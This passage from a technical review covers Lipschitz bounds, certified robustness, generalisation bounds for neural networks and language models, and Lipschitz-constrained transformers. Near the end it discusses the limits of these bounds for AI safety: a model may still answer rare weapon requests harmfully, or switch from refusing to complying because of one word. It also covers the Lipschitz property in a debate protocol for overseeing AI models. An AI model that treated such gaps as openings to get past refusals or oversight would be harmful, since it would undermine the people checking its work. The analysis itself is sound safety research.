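where Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. Brau and colleagues show that this is the ordinary Lipschitz certificate in another form. After the conversion by Ψ⁻¹, each smoothed score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however steep the original network is.

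Smoothed classifiers have certified a larger share of ImageNet images at radius 1 than LipNeXt has, but they need thousands or tens of thousands of runs per image to estimate the probabilities. Most tests therefore cover 1,000 images or fewer. The certificates can also be wrong, usually with an error rate below 0.1 per cent, which Hu and colleagues consider too high for security-critical uses. Their paper compares the two methods on computation and certainty but gives no accuracy figures for smoothing. Smoothing remains a serious alternative to restricting the weights for developers who have enough computing power and can accept a small chance of error.

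### Small distances and changes of meaning

Every certificate here covers a distance between pixel values, which is a poor measure of whether two pictures show the same thing. Raising every value in a 32-by-32 colour image by one level out of 255 moves the image by about 0.22. Nobody would notice the change, but it exceeds the standard radius of 36/255. Moving the object a few pixels to the left or photographing it from another angle usually changes the numbers far more. The network may still classify such images correctly, but the certificate does not guarantee it. A radius large enough to cover visible changes could also include some that should change the label, such as a few strokes that turn one digit into another.

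For text, researchers have replaced pixel distance with the number of edits needed to turn one passage into another. Brau and colleagues describe a network that certifies in a single pass a number of edits that cannot change its answer. But a single edit can reverse a passage's meaning. The method is also hard to apply to current language models because their attention is unbounded. Researchers have built transformers with bounded attention, but according to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

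## Predicting error on unseen data from the size of the weights

A certified radius applies only to one image and those close to it, but developers also want to know how many new images a network will label wrongly. Training error is a poor guide, because a large network can memorise even random labels. Generalisation bounds put an upper limit on the gap between training error and the average error on new data from the same source. They treat the training examples as random draws from that source, and they hold only with a chosen probability, such as 99 per cent, because the sample may be unrepresentative.

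### From the number of weights to their size

Baum and Haussler (1988), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, worked out how many examples a network must learn before it is almost certain to do well on new ones. The number required grew at least as fast as the number of weights, but in practice networks often did well with far fewer examples than weights.

Bartlett (1998), in *The Sample Complexity of Pattern-Classification with Neural Networks*, argued that the size of the weights can matter more than their number. His earlier conference paper, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, gives the main result for networks of sigmoid units, which squash any input smoothly into a fixed range. Suppose that the absolute values of the weights entering each unit add up to at most A. Apart from logarithmic factors, the gap is then at most proportional to

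(cA)^(l(l+1)/2) / √m

where l is the number of layers, m is the number of training examples and c is a constant. The number of units does not appear, so a layer can be as wide as the developer likes. Small weights keep each sigmoid near the middle of its range, where it is almost a straight line, and a large network then behaves much like a simple linear one.

The result is much weaker for deeper networks. Doubling A multiplies the number of examples needed by 64 in a two-layer network and by about a billion in a five-layer one. Bartlett nevertheless saw the theorem as support for weight decay and for early stopping, which ends training before the weights grow large.

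### The spectral bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound that uses the spectral norms of the matrices. Without its constant, its logarithms and a small allowance for an unlucky sample, it states that

error on new data ≤ (share of training examples with a lead below γ) + B · P · T / (γ √n)

Here n is the number of training examples and B is the typical length of an input vector. The lead, which statisticians call the margin, now refers to the lead of the correct class. Anyone applying the bound can choose γ. A higher γ makes the last term smaller, but more training examples then have a lead below γ.

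P is the product of the matrices' spectral norms. As with the certified radius, the lead can be interpreted only together with P. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound containing the lead but not the norms would be invalid.

T is a correction term:

T = (Σ (bᵢ / sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2), summed over the matrices

where sᵢ is the spectral norm of matrix i. To find bᵢ, subtract a reference matrix chosen before training, such as the random starting weights, and add up the lengths of the rows of the difference. The correction is needed because the spectral norm measures only the largest stretch. A matrix that triples one coordinate and erases 999 others has a spectral norm of 3, and so does a matrix that triples all 1,000. With zero as the reference, b/s is 1 for the first matrix and 1,000 for the second.

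The bound can be very large for plausible values. Suppose five matrices each have 1,000 rows and a spectral norm of 2, and training has moved each row by a distance of 0.2. Then b is 200, b/s is 100, T is about 1,118 and P is 32. With 60,000 training examples, inputs of length 10 and a lead of 10, the last term is 32 × 1,118 / 245, or about 146. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. Bringing this term below 1 would take about 1.3 billion examples, and the omitted constant and logarithms would raise that number.

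The table repeats the calculation for other depths and norms, keeping b/s at 100 and the other values unchanged.

| Matrices | Spectral norm of each | Product P | Correction T | Last term of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 32 | 1,118 | 146 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1,118 | 4.6 |
| 24 | 2 | 17 million | 11,758 | 805 million |
| 24 | 1 | 1 | 11,758 | 48 |

Limiting every spectral norm to 1 therefore does not make the bound useful in this example. The bound would realistically be even looser, since a network with a product of 1 could hardly achieve the assumed lead of 10 on inputs of length 10. A cleverer proof could not just remove the product. Bartlett and colleagues showed that the standard measure of complexity for the set of all networks whose product is at most r grows at least in proportion to r.

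They used the bound to compare learning tasks rather than to guarantee an error rate. They trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with the real labels and again with random ones. The leads looked similar in both cases, but once divided by the complexity P · T and the size of the inputs, they were clearly smaller for the random labels, which are harder to learn. Weight decay made no visible difference to these adjusted leads.

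### Tests on thousands of networks

A bound can be far too large and still rank networks in the right order. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this for more than 40 measures on over 10,000 image classifiers in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. In the main experiment, they varied seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate, over three values each. They trained every network to about the same low training loss, so that differences in fit to the training data would not determine the ranking.

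They used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the order given by each measure with the order of the actual gaps. The correlation is 1 if the two orders agree for every pair of networks, −1 if they disagree for every pair, and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Measure | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | 23% |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.263 | 37% |
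| Overall size of the weights | 0.073 | 54% |
| Path norm, which combines the weights along every route from input to output | 0.373 | 69% |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.484 | 74% |

Sharpness measures how little the weights have to change, relative to their size, before the training error rises noticeably. The norms of the weights alone do not determine it.

The spectral bound did worse than chance. Much of its failure came from depth, because each extra layer adds a factor to the product, but the deeper networks in this experiment usually had smaller gaps. The correlation was also negative for each of the other six settings. For example, more dropout, which switches off random units during training, usually reduced the gap but increased the norms. Jiang and colleagues caution that they tested only fairly small convolutional networks on two sets of images.

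*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objected that averages can hide complete failures. They compared networks that differed in one setting, such as a depth of 2 or 3, and repeated each comparison with different random seeds. Across 1.6 million comparisons, each of the 24 measures had at least one case in which it predicted the wrong direction every time. Measures based on norms outperformed the others when only the learning rate changed. But some of them rose when the training set grew, although more data generally reduces the gap between training and test error.

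A simple linear classifier helps explain why such correlations are unreliable. Its error does not depend on the norm of its weights, since rescaling them leaves every prediction unchanged. According to Dziugaite and colleagues, the norm may still correlate with the error, because both depend on how the data affected training. The correlation can then disappear if the norm is changed directly, as a constraint on the weights does.

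### Bounds that grow with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, examined the effect of training set size. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on handwritten digits until the correct class outscored every other class by at least 10 on 99 per cent of the training examples. As the number of examples m grew, the test error fell in proportion to 1/m^0.43, but the product of the spectral norms grew about as fast as m. The spectral bound of 2017 and a closely related bound therefore rose at least as fast as m^0.68. With ten times as much data, the test error falls by a factor of 2.7, while the bounds rise almost fivefold.

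These figures come from training on one example at a time. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, but Nagarajan and Kolter suspected a problem with the method of proof. Nearly all such bounds rely on uniform convergence, which requires the training error to be close to the true error for every network in a set at once. This is easier to satisfy for a smaller set, so they considered only classifiers that training produces and whose true error is below some small ε. They proved that, in several constructed examples, uniform convergence still gives a gap of at least 1 − ε between the two errors. For a typical training set, at least one of these classifiers gets nearly all the training examples wrong, even though it is almost always right on new data.

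Their proof concerns training without an explicit limit on the weights, and they say uniform convergence might still work with one, such as weight decay. The tests of existing measures also used networks whose norms were mostly unconstrained. These results are strong evidence against using the spectral bound to predict the error of an ordinary network, but weaker evidence about networks trained under a hard constraint.

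### Counting the models that fit in a small file

Bounds that work for language models restrict how many different models training could have produced. They depend on the size of the file needed to store the model and do not limit how large the weights can be. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces the approach to 2018 and 2019 work on compressing neural networks.

The argument is simplest for a classifier that makes no mistakes on its n training examples. Suppose its true error rate is ε. The probability that it labels n random examples correctly is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are only 2^C different files of C bits, so at most 2^C models can be stored in one. The probability that any of them with an error rate of at least ε labels all n examples correctly is therefore at most 2^C · e^(−εn). Setting this equal to a small probability δ gives

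ε = (C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives a proof that also covers files of different lengths. With a file of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the error rate is at most 0.7 per cent. With a file of a million bits, the formula gives a limit of 693 per cent, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100 per cent. Developers must fix the file format before they see the training data, but they can then use any training method to choose the model.

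If the model does make mistakes, a similar argument limits the gap between its training loss and its expected loss to

Δ · √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible loss. For a language model, the usual loss is the number of bits of surprise at the next token: 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, 10 bits for a probability of about one in a thousand. This loss has no upper limit, because the probability can be arbitrarily close to zero.

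*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) points out that a limit on the loss derived from the weights grows exponentially with the number of layers, much like a Lipschitz bound, and is far too large to use. The paper instead limits the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small share α of random guessing. If α is 0.01 and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, every token has a probability of at least 0.01/50,257, so the loss cannot exceed about 22 bits.

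They also needed a very small file. Their method, SubLoRA, starts from random weights that a short seed can reproduce, and adds low-rank adapters to some of the matrices. A fixed random projection calculates all the adapters' entries from a much shorter list of numbers, and training changes only this list. Finally, they round the numbers to a few levels and compress them.

This gave a bound of 12.09 bits per token for passages drawn at random from a fixed collection of text, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. The bound on how often the model's first choice of token is wrong was 96.17 per cent. These were the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models, but the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text.

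### Bounds for models that people use

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang et al., 2024) increases n by counting tokens instead of documents. Tokens in a passage depend on one another, so the original argument does not apply. But the difference between a token's loss and its expected loss given the preceding text has mean zero, whatever that text is, and this is enough to prove almost the same formula.

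With 1.2 trillion tokens, they could use models that others had compressed only by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Their largest model was LLaMA2-70B, with 70 billion weights stored at 2 to 4 bits each. At 2 bits, the weights take up 140 billion bits and the square root in the formula is about 0.20. LLaMA 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so with α = 0.01 the loss can vary by about 21.6 bits. The formula therefore adds about 4.3 bits per token to the training loss. Random guessing gives a loss of 15 bits, so the bound is meaningful if the training loss is below about 10.7 bits. At 16 bits per weight, the formula would add 12.3 bits, and the training loss would have to be below about 2.7.

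A bound of 4.3 bits is still high, since it corresponds to giving the correct tokens about one twentieth of the probability. It also covers only the average loss on newly drawn next tokens for contexts already in the data, not the loss in new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this is still informative because many different tokens can follow most contexts. They also found that the chat versions of LLaMA had looser bounds than the originals because dialogue training had made them worse at predicting ordinary text, so a tighter bound does not indicate that a model is a better assistant.

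*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi et al., 2025) extended such guarantees to models whose size and training data are balanced to make the best use of computing power, quantising the weights to 4 bits each. *Requential Coding* (2026) improved on this with a compression method based on training data that models generate themselves. For models of different sizes trained on 2 billion tokens, its bounds tightened as the models grew, following the same trend as the real test loss. Quantisation gave competitive bounds only for small models trained on unusually large amounts of data.

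After pretraining, developers can treat the original model as given and count only the bits that describe the change. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does this for models trained on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the recurring features in a model's activations instead of its weights. Its bound on the loss of GPT-2 Small is 14.84 bits, just below the 15.62 for random guessing, while the measured loss was 7.37. With a smaller sample of text, the bound rose to 20.11, which is vacuous because it exceeds the loss for random guessing.

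A developer who only wants to know the average error can more easily estimate it on test examples the model has never seen. There is then only one model to consider, so C is zero. With 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.01, the true error rate is at most 1.5 percentage points above the measured one, however large the model or its weights. Compression bounds are therefore mainly useful as an explanation. They prove that a model has found regularities in its data, because a file that small could not hold so much memorised text.

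### Average error and harmful answers

Even a tight bound would limit only the average error on data like the training data. Suppose it guaranteed an error rate below 1 per cent, and one request in 10,000 asked for help with a weapon. The model could answer every such request wrongly and add only 0.01 percentage points to its error rate. The bound also assumes that inputs arrive at random, which is false when an attacker searches for inputs that make the model fail.

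For language models, the loss is averaged over tokens as well as requests. A refusal and a harmful reply may begin to differ at a single token. If the model gives the safe token a probability of one in a thousand, the loss on that token is about 10 bits. Averaged over 10,000 tokens, that adds about 0.001 bits per token, far less than the 4.3 bits that the formula allows for LLaMA2-70B.

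## Transformers trained under an enforced Lipschitz bound

A Lipschitz bound, unlike a limit on average error, holds for every input, including one chosen by an attacker. Newhouse and colleagues knew of no earlier transformer trained with such a bound enforced throughout training. They trained several, the largest with 145 million weights, about the size of the smallest GPT-2 model from 2019. This required them to replace the parts of a transformer that have no Lipschitz bound, keep every weight matrix within a limit after each training step, and calculate the whole network's bound from those limits.

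### Why standard attention has no bound

Attention multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key. The softmax function turns these products into positive shares that add up to 1, and the update is the average of the values, weighted by those shares.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that no Lipschitz bound holds for dot-product self-attention on all inputs. Suppose each vector is a single number, all three matrices equal 1, and three tokens have the values 0, 10 and −10. The first token's match with every token is 0, so each gets a share of one third and the weighted average is 0. If the first token moves to 0.1, its matches become 0.01, 1 and −1. The shares are then about 25, 66 and 9 per cent, and the average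 is 5.8, so the output has moved 58 times as far as the input. With the other two tokens at 100 and −100, the same step moves the output by almost 100, about 1,000 times as far as the input. The shares shift faster when the other tokens are more widely spread, and there is no limit on how widely they can be spread.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) treats this as a minor restriction in practice, because a model has only finitely many possible inputs, which means their vectors have a maximum size. The Lipschitz constant is then finite, but it can still be very large. In the example, the slope at zero is 67 when the other tokens are at 10 and −10, and 6,667 when they are at 100 and −100. Kim and colleagues proposed a different form of attention that compares queries and keys by the distance between them. It has a bound for inputs of any size if queries and keys use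 the same matrix, but the bound grows with the length of the text.

### Replacing the parts without a bound

LipsFormer, which Qi and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an earlier attempt at a transformer with a Lipschitz bound. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, it changes the normalisation, attention, residual connections and starting weights. It does not limit the weight matrices during training, so developers can calculate the bound only afterwards. When Newhouse and colleagues trained their own version of LipsFormer as a language model, the bound was about 10^130.

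Their own design measures a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so a vector of ones has size 1 in any dimension. The matching matrix norm is the spectral norm for square matrices and a rescaled spectral norm for other shapes. They made four changes to the standard transformer.

Standard attention divides the dot product of each query and key by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. This suits unrelated vectors, because the dot product of two random vectors of size 1 is typically about √d. But if the two vectors point the same way, their dot product is d. Newhouse and colleagues therefore divide by d. If the queries, keys and values are no larger than 1, this keeps the result between −1 and 1 and gives attention a Lipschitz bound of 1. Newhouse and colleagues also divide the output of attention by 3, because a change in the input reaches the output through the query,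 the key and the value.

In the residual connections, they use a weighted average instead of a sum, as Parseval networks do:

(1 − 1/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x)

where N is the number of residual connections, 24 in the largest models. Both this change and the division by d come from work on the modular norm, a way of measuring a whole network's weights, by Large and colleagues (2024).

The blocks between the attention layers use GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU whose slope reaches about 1.1289, so Newhouse and colleagues divide its output by that number to keep the slope to about 1. They remove the normalisation layers and instead limit the size of the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the start of the network, to 1. If every matrix also has a norm of 1, the stack of layers has a Lipschitz bound of 1 at any depth.

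### Seven ways to hold a matrix to its limit

Newhouse and colleagues compared seven methods of controlling the weight matrices during training. The table shows how each would ideally change a matrix with singular values of 3, 2.5 and 1, given a limit of 2 and a strength of 10 per cent for the two forms of decay.

| Method | Effect on the singular values | Result | Did the limit hold with Muon? |
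|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Shrinks all by the same proportion | 2.7, 2.25, 0.9 | Yes, at a level set by the decay |
| Spectral weight decay | Shrinks only the largest | 2.7, 2.5, 1 | Sets no limit in advance |
| Spectral normalisation | Rescales all so that the largest meets the limit | 2, 1.67, 0.67 | Yes |
| Stiefel projection | Moves all to the same value | 2, 2, 2 | Yes |
| Spectral hammer | Sets only the largest to the limit | 2, 2.5, 1 | No |
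| Spectral soft cap and hard cap | Lower only those above the limit | 2, 2, 1 | Yes |

Newhouse and colleagues designed the spectral hammer for AdamW, whose updates tend to enlarge only a few singular values at a time. Muon enlarges many at once, but the hammer corrects only one per step.

With Muon, ordinary weight decay of strength λ caps the spectral norm at 1/λ, as mentioned earlier. To see why, suppose a matrix has norm w before a training step with learning rate η. Decay multiplies the norm by 1 − ηλ, and Muon then adds an update whose norm is at most η. The norm of a sum is never more than the sum of the norms, so

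w_new ≤ (1 − ηλ) · w + η

Subtracting 1/λ from both sides gives

w_new − 1/λ ≤ (1 − ηλ) · (w − 1/λ)

If w is below 1/λ, the right-hand side is negative and the norm stays below 1/λ. If w is above 1/λ, the excess shrinks by at least a fraction ηλ at every step. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.02, the limit is 10 and any excess halves at least every 350 steps or so. AdamW gives no such guarantee, because the spectral norm of its updates has no known limit. Chen and colleagues showed in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 that Muon with weight decay implicitly solves a constrained problem, minimizing the loss over matrices whose spectral norm is within the limit.

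Weight decay achieves its limit by shrinking every singular value, including those that are already small. The spectral soft cap mostly spares these. It applies two polynomials in turn to each singular value x:

x − αx³, then x + αx³

The two polynomials nearly cancel when x is small. After each step, the program sets α to the smallest value that brings a singular value at the limit back down after the largest increase Muon could have caused. With a limit of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the singular value could reach 1.01, so α has to be about 0.058. The soft cap then lowers 1.01 to 1 but takes only 0.0003 off a singular value of 0.5, whereas weight decay strong enough to lower 1.01 to 1 would take off 0.005. As in Muon, the program applies the polynomials to the whole matrix without computing its singular values. Newhouse and colleagues proved that the soft cap keeps the norm within the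 limit under Muon.

The comparison of methods involved training about 1,600 small image classifiers and 800 small transformers. Weight decay and spectral normalisation both reached a lower loss with a smaller Lipschitz bound under Muon than under AdamW. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10 with Muon, spectral normalisation and the two caps had smaller bounds than weight decay and came within one percentage point of its accuracy. The remaining methods came within four points.

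### From the matrices to the whole network

The bound for attention depends on how large its inputs can be, so the calculation first bounds the size of the activations. The embeddings have size at most 1. An MLP block, which has two matrices, can multiply the size by at most the product of their norms, and attention by at most the product of the norms of its value and output matrices. Averaging in the residual connection dampens each increase.

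Once these sizes are known, the program follows the Lipschitz bound L through the network. Each residual connection changes it to

L_new = (1 − 1/N) · L + (1/N) · L · L_block

If both matrices in an MLP block have norm 1, L_block is 1 and L does not change. If both have norm 16, L_block is 256, and with N = 24 the residual connection multiplies L by 23/24 + 256/24, or about 11.6. The largest models contain 12 MLP blocks, and the table shows how much these blocks alone multiply L under several norm limits.

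| Largest norm of each matrix | Bound of one MLP block | After averaging | Twelve such blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.125 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 64 | 3.6 | 5 million |
| 16 | 256 | 11.6 | 6 trillion |

Attention raises the bound far more. With all norms at 16 and inputs of size 1, the queries, keys and values can each reach size 16, which gives the averaging of the values a bound of 16 × 16, or 256. The matrices before and after it each contribute another factor of 16, for a total of 65,536. After the residual connection, the first attention block alone can multiply L by about 2,700. Later attention blocks have larger bounds because the bound grows with the square of the largest possible activation. If the preceding blocks can make the activations ten times larger, the next attention block's bound is 100 times larger. In the formula's worst case, the activations grow to about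 4 × 10^25 by the end of the network.

### Results on small networks

Newhouse and colleagues tested whether a smaller Lipschitz bound makes a classifier harder to fool. They trained two three-layer networks on CIFAR-10, one with Muon and the soft cap, the other with AdamW and weight decay. The first had a bound of 15.2 and the second 7,618.8, but both labelled about 45 per cent of unaltered images correctly. As adversarial changes to the images grew, the network with the smaller bound stayed more accurate. Its confidence in the correct class started lower and declined more slowly. They measured this by attacking 2,000 images, not by computing a certified radius. The two networks also used different optimisers, so the constraint may not account for the whole difference.

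Newhouse and colleagues trained a constrained transformer to predict the works of Shakespeare one character at a time. Even with a very small bound, below 2, it chose the correct next character 60 per cent of the time and reached a loss of 1.29. A well-known example model by Andrej Karpathy had a higher loss of 1.47, despite having twice as many layers and training for 2.5 times as many steps. However, Newhouse and colleagues note that Karpathy's model may not have been carefully tuned, and it used AdamW instead of Muon. Their best run reached a loss of 1.20 with a bound of about 6. To get these results, they had to halve the learning rate for each successive residual layer, counting back from the end of the network, and they don't know why this was necessary.

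### Results on internet text

The larger models were based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a harder benchmark in which programmers compete to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on internet text as fast as possible. Newhouse and colleagues used a version that needed 700 million tokens and three minutes on eight H100 chips. In the table, accuracy is the share of tokens for which the model's first choice is correct. The last column gives the largest single activation value.

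| Model | Limit on each matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun model | None | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | None | 10^130 | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 4.130 | 61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |
| Spectral hard cap | 8 | 10^105 | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 3.810 | 71 |
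| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 10^134 | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 3.582 | 103 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10 is far worse at predicting text than the speedrun model. Its loss corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 156, compared with 1 in 27 for the speedrun model. To match the speedrun model, Newhouse and colleagues had to raise the limit on each matrix to 16 and use four times as much training text.

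Even the bound of 10 depends on choices outside the matrices. The model multiplies its final scores by 8, so the rest of the network has a bound of only about 1.25. Shrinking all of a classifier's scores by the same factor doesn't change its labels, but doing this in a language model makes the token probabilities more nearly equal, so a small bound limits how confident the model can be. The fast approximation used for spectral normalisation also let the norms exceed their limits by about 10 per cent, so a strict guarantee has to use the matrices' actual norms.

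In a thesis completed two months earlier, *Duality, Weight Decay, and Metrized Deep Learning*, Newhouse (2025) reported the same accuracies for the three main models (60, 21 and 39.4 per cent) but different bounds (4, 600 and 10^274). Either the models or the calculation changed. In both versions, the bound is small only for the models that predict internet text poorly or were trained only on Shakespeare.

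### Is the network as sensitive as its bound allows?

A Lipschitz bound of 10^264 is too large to be a useful guarantee. A computer that stores numbers to 16 digits makes rounding errors of about one part in 10^16, and the bound would allow even an error that small, in an input of about size 1, to change the output by as much as 10^248.

The network may still respond mildly to real text. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, about a thousandth of the speedrun model's. It also trained without any of the usual stabilising measures, whereas training failed when Newhouse and colleagues removed those measures without limiting the matrices. They take the small activations as evidence that the network operates far from the worst case, and hope that such networks could use lower-precision arithmetic, which would make them less expensive to run. Hu and colleagues have since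 trained large Lipschitz image classifiers stably in low precision.

But a network with small activations can still be highly sensitive to its input. For example, the function sin(1,000x) stays between −1 and 1, but its slope reaches 1,000. It is also unclear from the figures whether the limits on the matrices keep the activations small. LipsFormer was trained without such limits, and its largest activation was only 61. The speedrun model also differs in other ways, including its activation function, which squares its input and so easily produces large numbers.

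The observed activations can show how much of the bound comes from worst-case assumptions about their size. If no activation exceeded 160, the same formulas with every norm at 16 would give a bound of about 10^107. That would remove most of the exponent, but the bound would remain vacuous because the calculation also assumes that every block stretches the direction that the previous block stretched most.

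Measuring how far the output moves when the embeddings change slightly would give better evidence. Khromov and Singh did this for image classifiers and found sensitivities many orders of magnitude below the product bound. For the larger models, Newhouse and colleagues report only the size of the activations. Their data page, *Lipschitz Bounded Neural Networks*, includes the trained CIFAR-10 and Shakespeare models but not the larger ones. Other researchers would have to retrain those, which takes less than ten minutes on eight H100 chips. Even a low measured sensitivity would apply only to the texts tested, so it could not replace the missing guarantee.

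### Does a small bound have to make a model worse?

The poor result at a bound of 10 might mean that good language models need steep functions, or only that this design and training method waste much of the permitted slope. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, show that a transformer with a strict bound can in principle be very flexible. Each of their MLP layers computes

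x − τ · Wᵀ · ReLU(Wx + b)

which has a Lipschitz bound of 1 if τ is between 0 and 2 divided by the square of W's spectral norm. With W = 1 and b = 0, for example, the slope is 1 for negative x and 1 − τ for positive x, so it stays between −1 and 1. Their attention layers follow a similar pattern, with a step size that depends on how large the inputs can be.

The whole transformer has a Lipschitz bound of 1 with respect to the token it is processing when the surrounding text stays fixed, and a finite bound when that text changes. Furuya and colleagues measure changes in the surrounding text with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the vectors of one text must move to match those of the other. They proved that, for inputs of limited size, these transformers can approximate as closely as desired any single-output function that satisfies the same two bounds.

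This rules out one explanation for poor accuracy, at least for their design, which is that the layers cannot represent some functions of this kind that the bound permits. It does not show that training would find the right function, or that a function with a small bound can predict internet text well. The architecture also differs from the one Newhouse and colleagues trained.

A limit on the spectral norm can waste capacity in a more specific way. Pethick (2026), in *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, studied models that apply the same block many times before answering, so that they can spend more computation on harder questions. At each pass, the model mixes the encoded question u with the block's output:

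z_new = β · u + (1 − β) · T(z)

If the block T has a Lipschitz bound L, each pass multiplies the distance between any two states by at most (1 − β) · L. With β = 0.5, the states converge whenever L is below 2. The same argument shows that the drone's motor commands settle, but here it requires a small bound on only one block instead of a whole network.

Many current language models use SwiGLU MLP blocks, which multiply two sets of hidden values. Pethick found that the bound for such a block depends on the length of each matrix's longest row as well as on its spectral norm. If a developer limits only the spectral norm, making the block wider may not improve the model. In a matrix with more rows than columns, that limit also caps the sum of the squared weights, and adding rows doesn't raise the cap. If the matrix has 16 times as many rows as columns, with equal singular values and equal row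 lengths, each row is only a quarter as long as the spectral norm allows, so each hidden value carries a weaker signal.

Pethick trained blocks of different widths to reproduce the labels given by another block, whose width was 16 times the number of inputs. Under a tight spectral limit, widening the trained block from 4 to 16 times the number of inputs did not improve accuracy, which went from 56.1 to 55.3 per cent. With limits on both the spectral norm and the row lengths, chosen to give the same guaranteed bound, accuracy rose from 68.0 to 72.9 per cent. The plateau disappeared when the spectral limit was loose. Two constraints with the same Lipschitz guarantee can therefore lead to very different accuracy, although this was an artificial task for a single block. According to the same analysis, blocks without the multiplication, such as those of Newhouse and colleagues, need only spectral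 limits.

Pethick's analysis also suggests a way to keep the normalisation layers. The usual layer adds a small number ε before dividing a vector by its size, and its Lipschitz constant is its gain divided by √ε. With a gain of 1, the constant is 1,000 when ε = 0.000001 but 1 when ε = 1. A layer with the larger ε would also keep the activations from growing with depth, and that growth is a major source of the bound of 10^264.

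### Distance between embeddings and distance in meaning

Even a bound small enough to be informative would limit only how much the scores change relative to the distance between embeddings. Newhouse and colleagues define the distance between two texts as the largest distance between their embeddings at any position. Replacing one word therefore counts as much as replacing every word with one equally far away. Inserting a word near the beginning shifts every later word, so it can count as a large change even if the meaning stays the same.

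The distances between individual embeddings also don't match differences in meaning. Training adjusts the embeddings to help predict the next token, which tends to place words used in similar ways near each other. "Two" and "ten" may therefore be closer together than two spellings of the same word, although swapping "two" and "ten" in the instructions for a medicine could be fatal.

The bound also permits large changes when one word replaces another. Two unrelated embeddings of size 1 are about 1.4 apart, so with a bound of 10, the root-mean-square change in the scores can reach 14. Raising one token's score by 14 makes it 1.2 million times more likely relative to a token whose score stays the same. The bound therefore does not rule out the model with 21.2 per cent accuracy going from refusing a request to granting it because of a single word.

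The bound covers changes much smaller than the gap between two tokens. Such changes can come from rounding errors or from someone with access to the model's internals altering the embeddings directly, but not from typing different text.

### What "Lipschitz" means in a debate protocol

Newhouse and colleagues list AI safety protocols among the possible uses of Lipschitz bounds and cite one example, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). That paper considers tasks too long for a person to check in full, such as drafting a complex contract. Two AI models argue over whether the work is correct, and a verifier settles the dispute by asking people to judge only a small, fixed number of steps. A later paper, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), studies protocols with one model instead of two.

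Human judgements vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat each answer as a random yes or no. They call the procedure for checking the work K-Lipschitz if changing the probability of each human answer by at most δ changes the probability of the final verdict by at most Kδ. Suppose the procedure accepts a contract only if a person approves each of its 100 clauses. If each approval probability shifts by 0.001, the probability that the contract passes shifts by at most 0.1, so K is at most 100. In general, K grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. A small K keeps small errors in predicting people's answers from adding up to a different verdict.

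This K describes how the checking procedure depends on human judgement. It does not involve embeddings or the debating models' weights. Limiting the spectral norms of those weights would not reduce K, and K can be small even if the models have no Lipschitz bound.

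## Keeping weight matrices on a sphere or Stiefel manifold during pretraining

Newhouse and colleagues' constraints gave no useful guarantee for a good language model, but they let training run without the usual stabilising measures. Jeremy Bernstein, who took part in that work and helped create Muon, has since proposed constraining weights mainly to make training more predictable. In his September 2025 essay for Thinking Machines, *Modular Manifolds*, he went further than capping the spectral norm and kept every singular value of a matrix at one.

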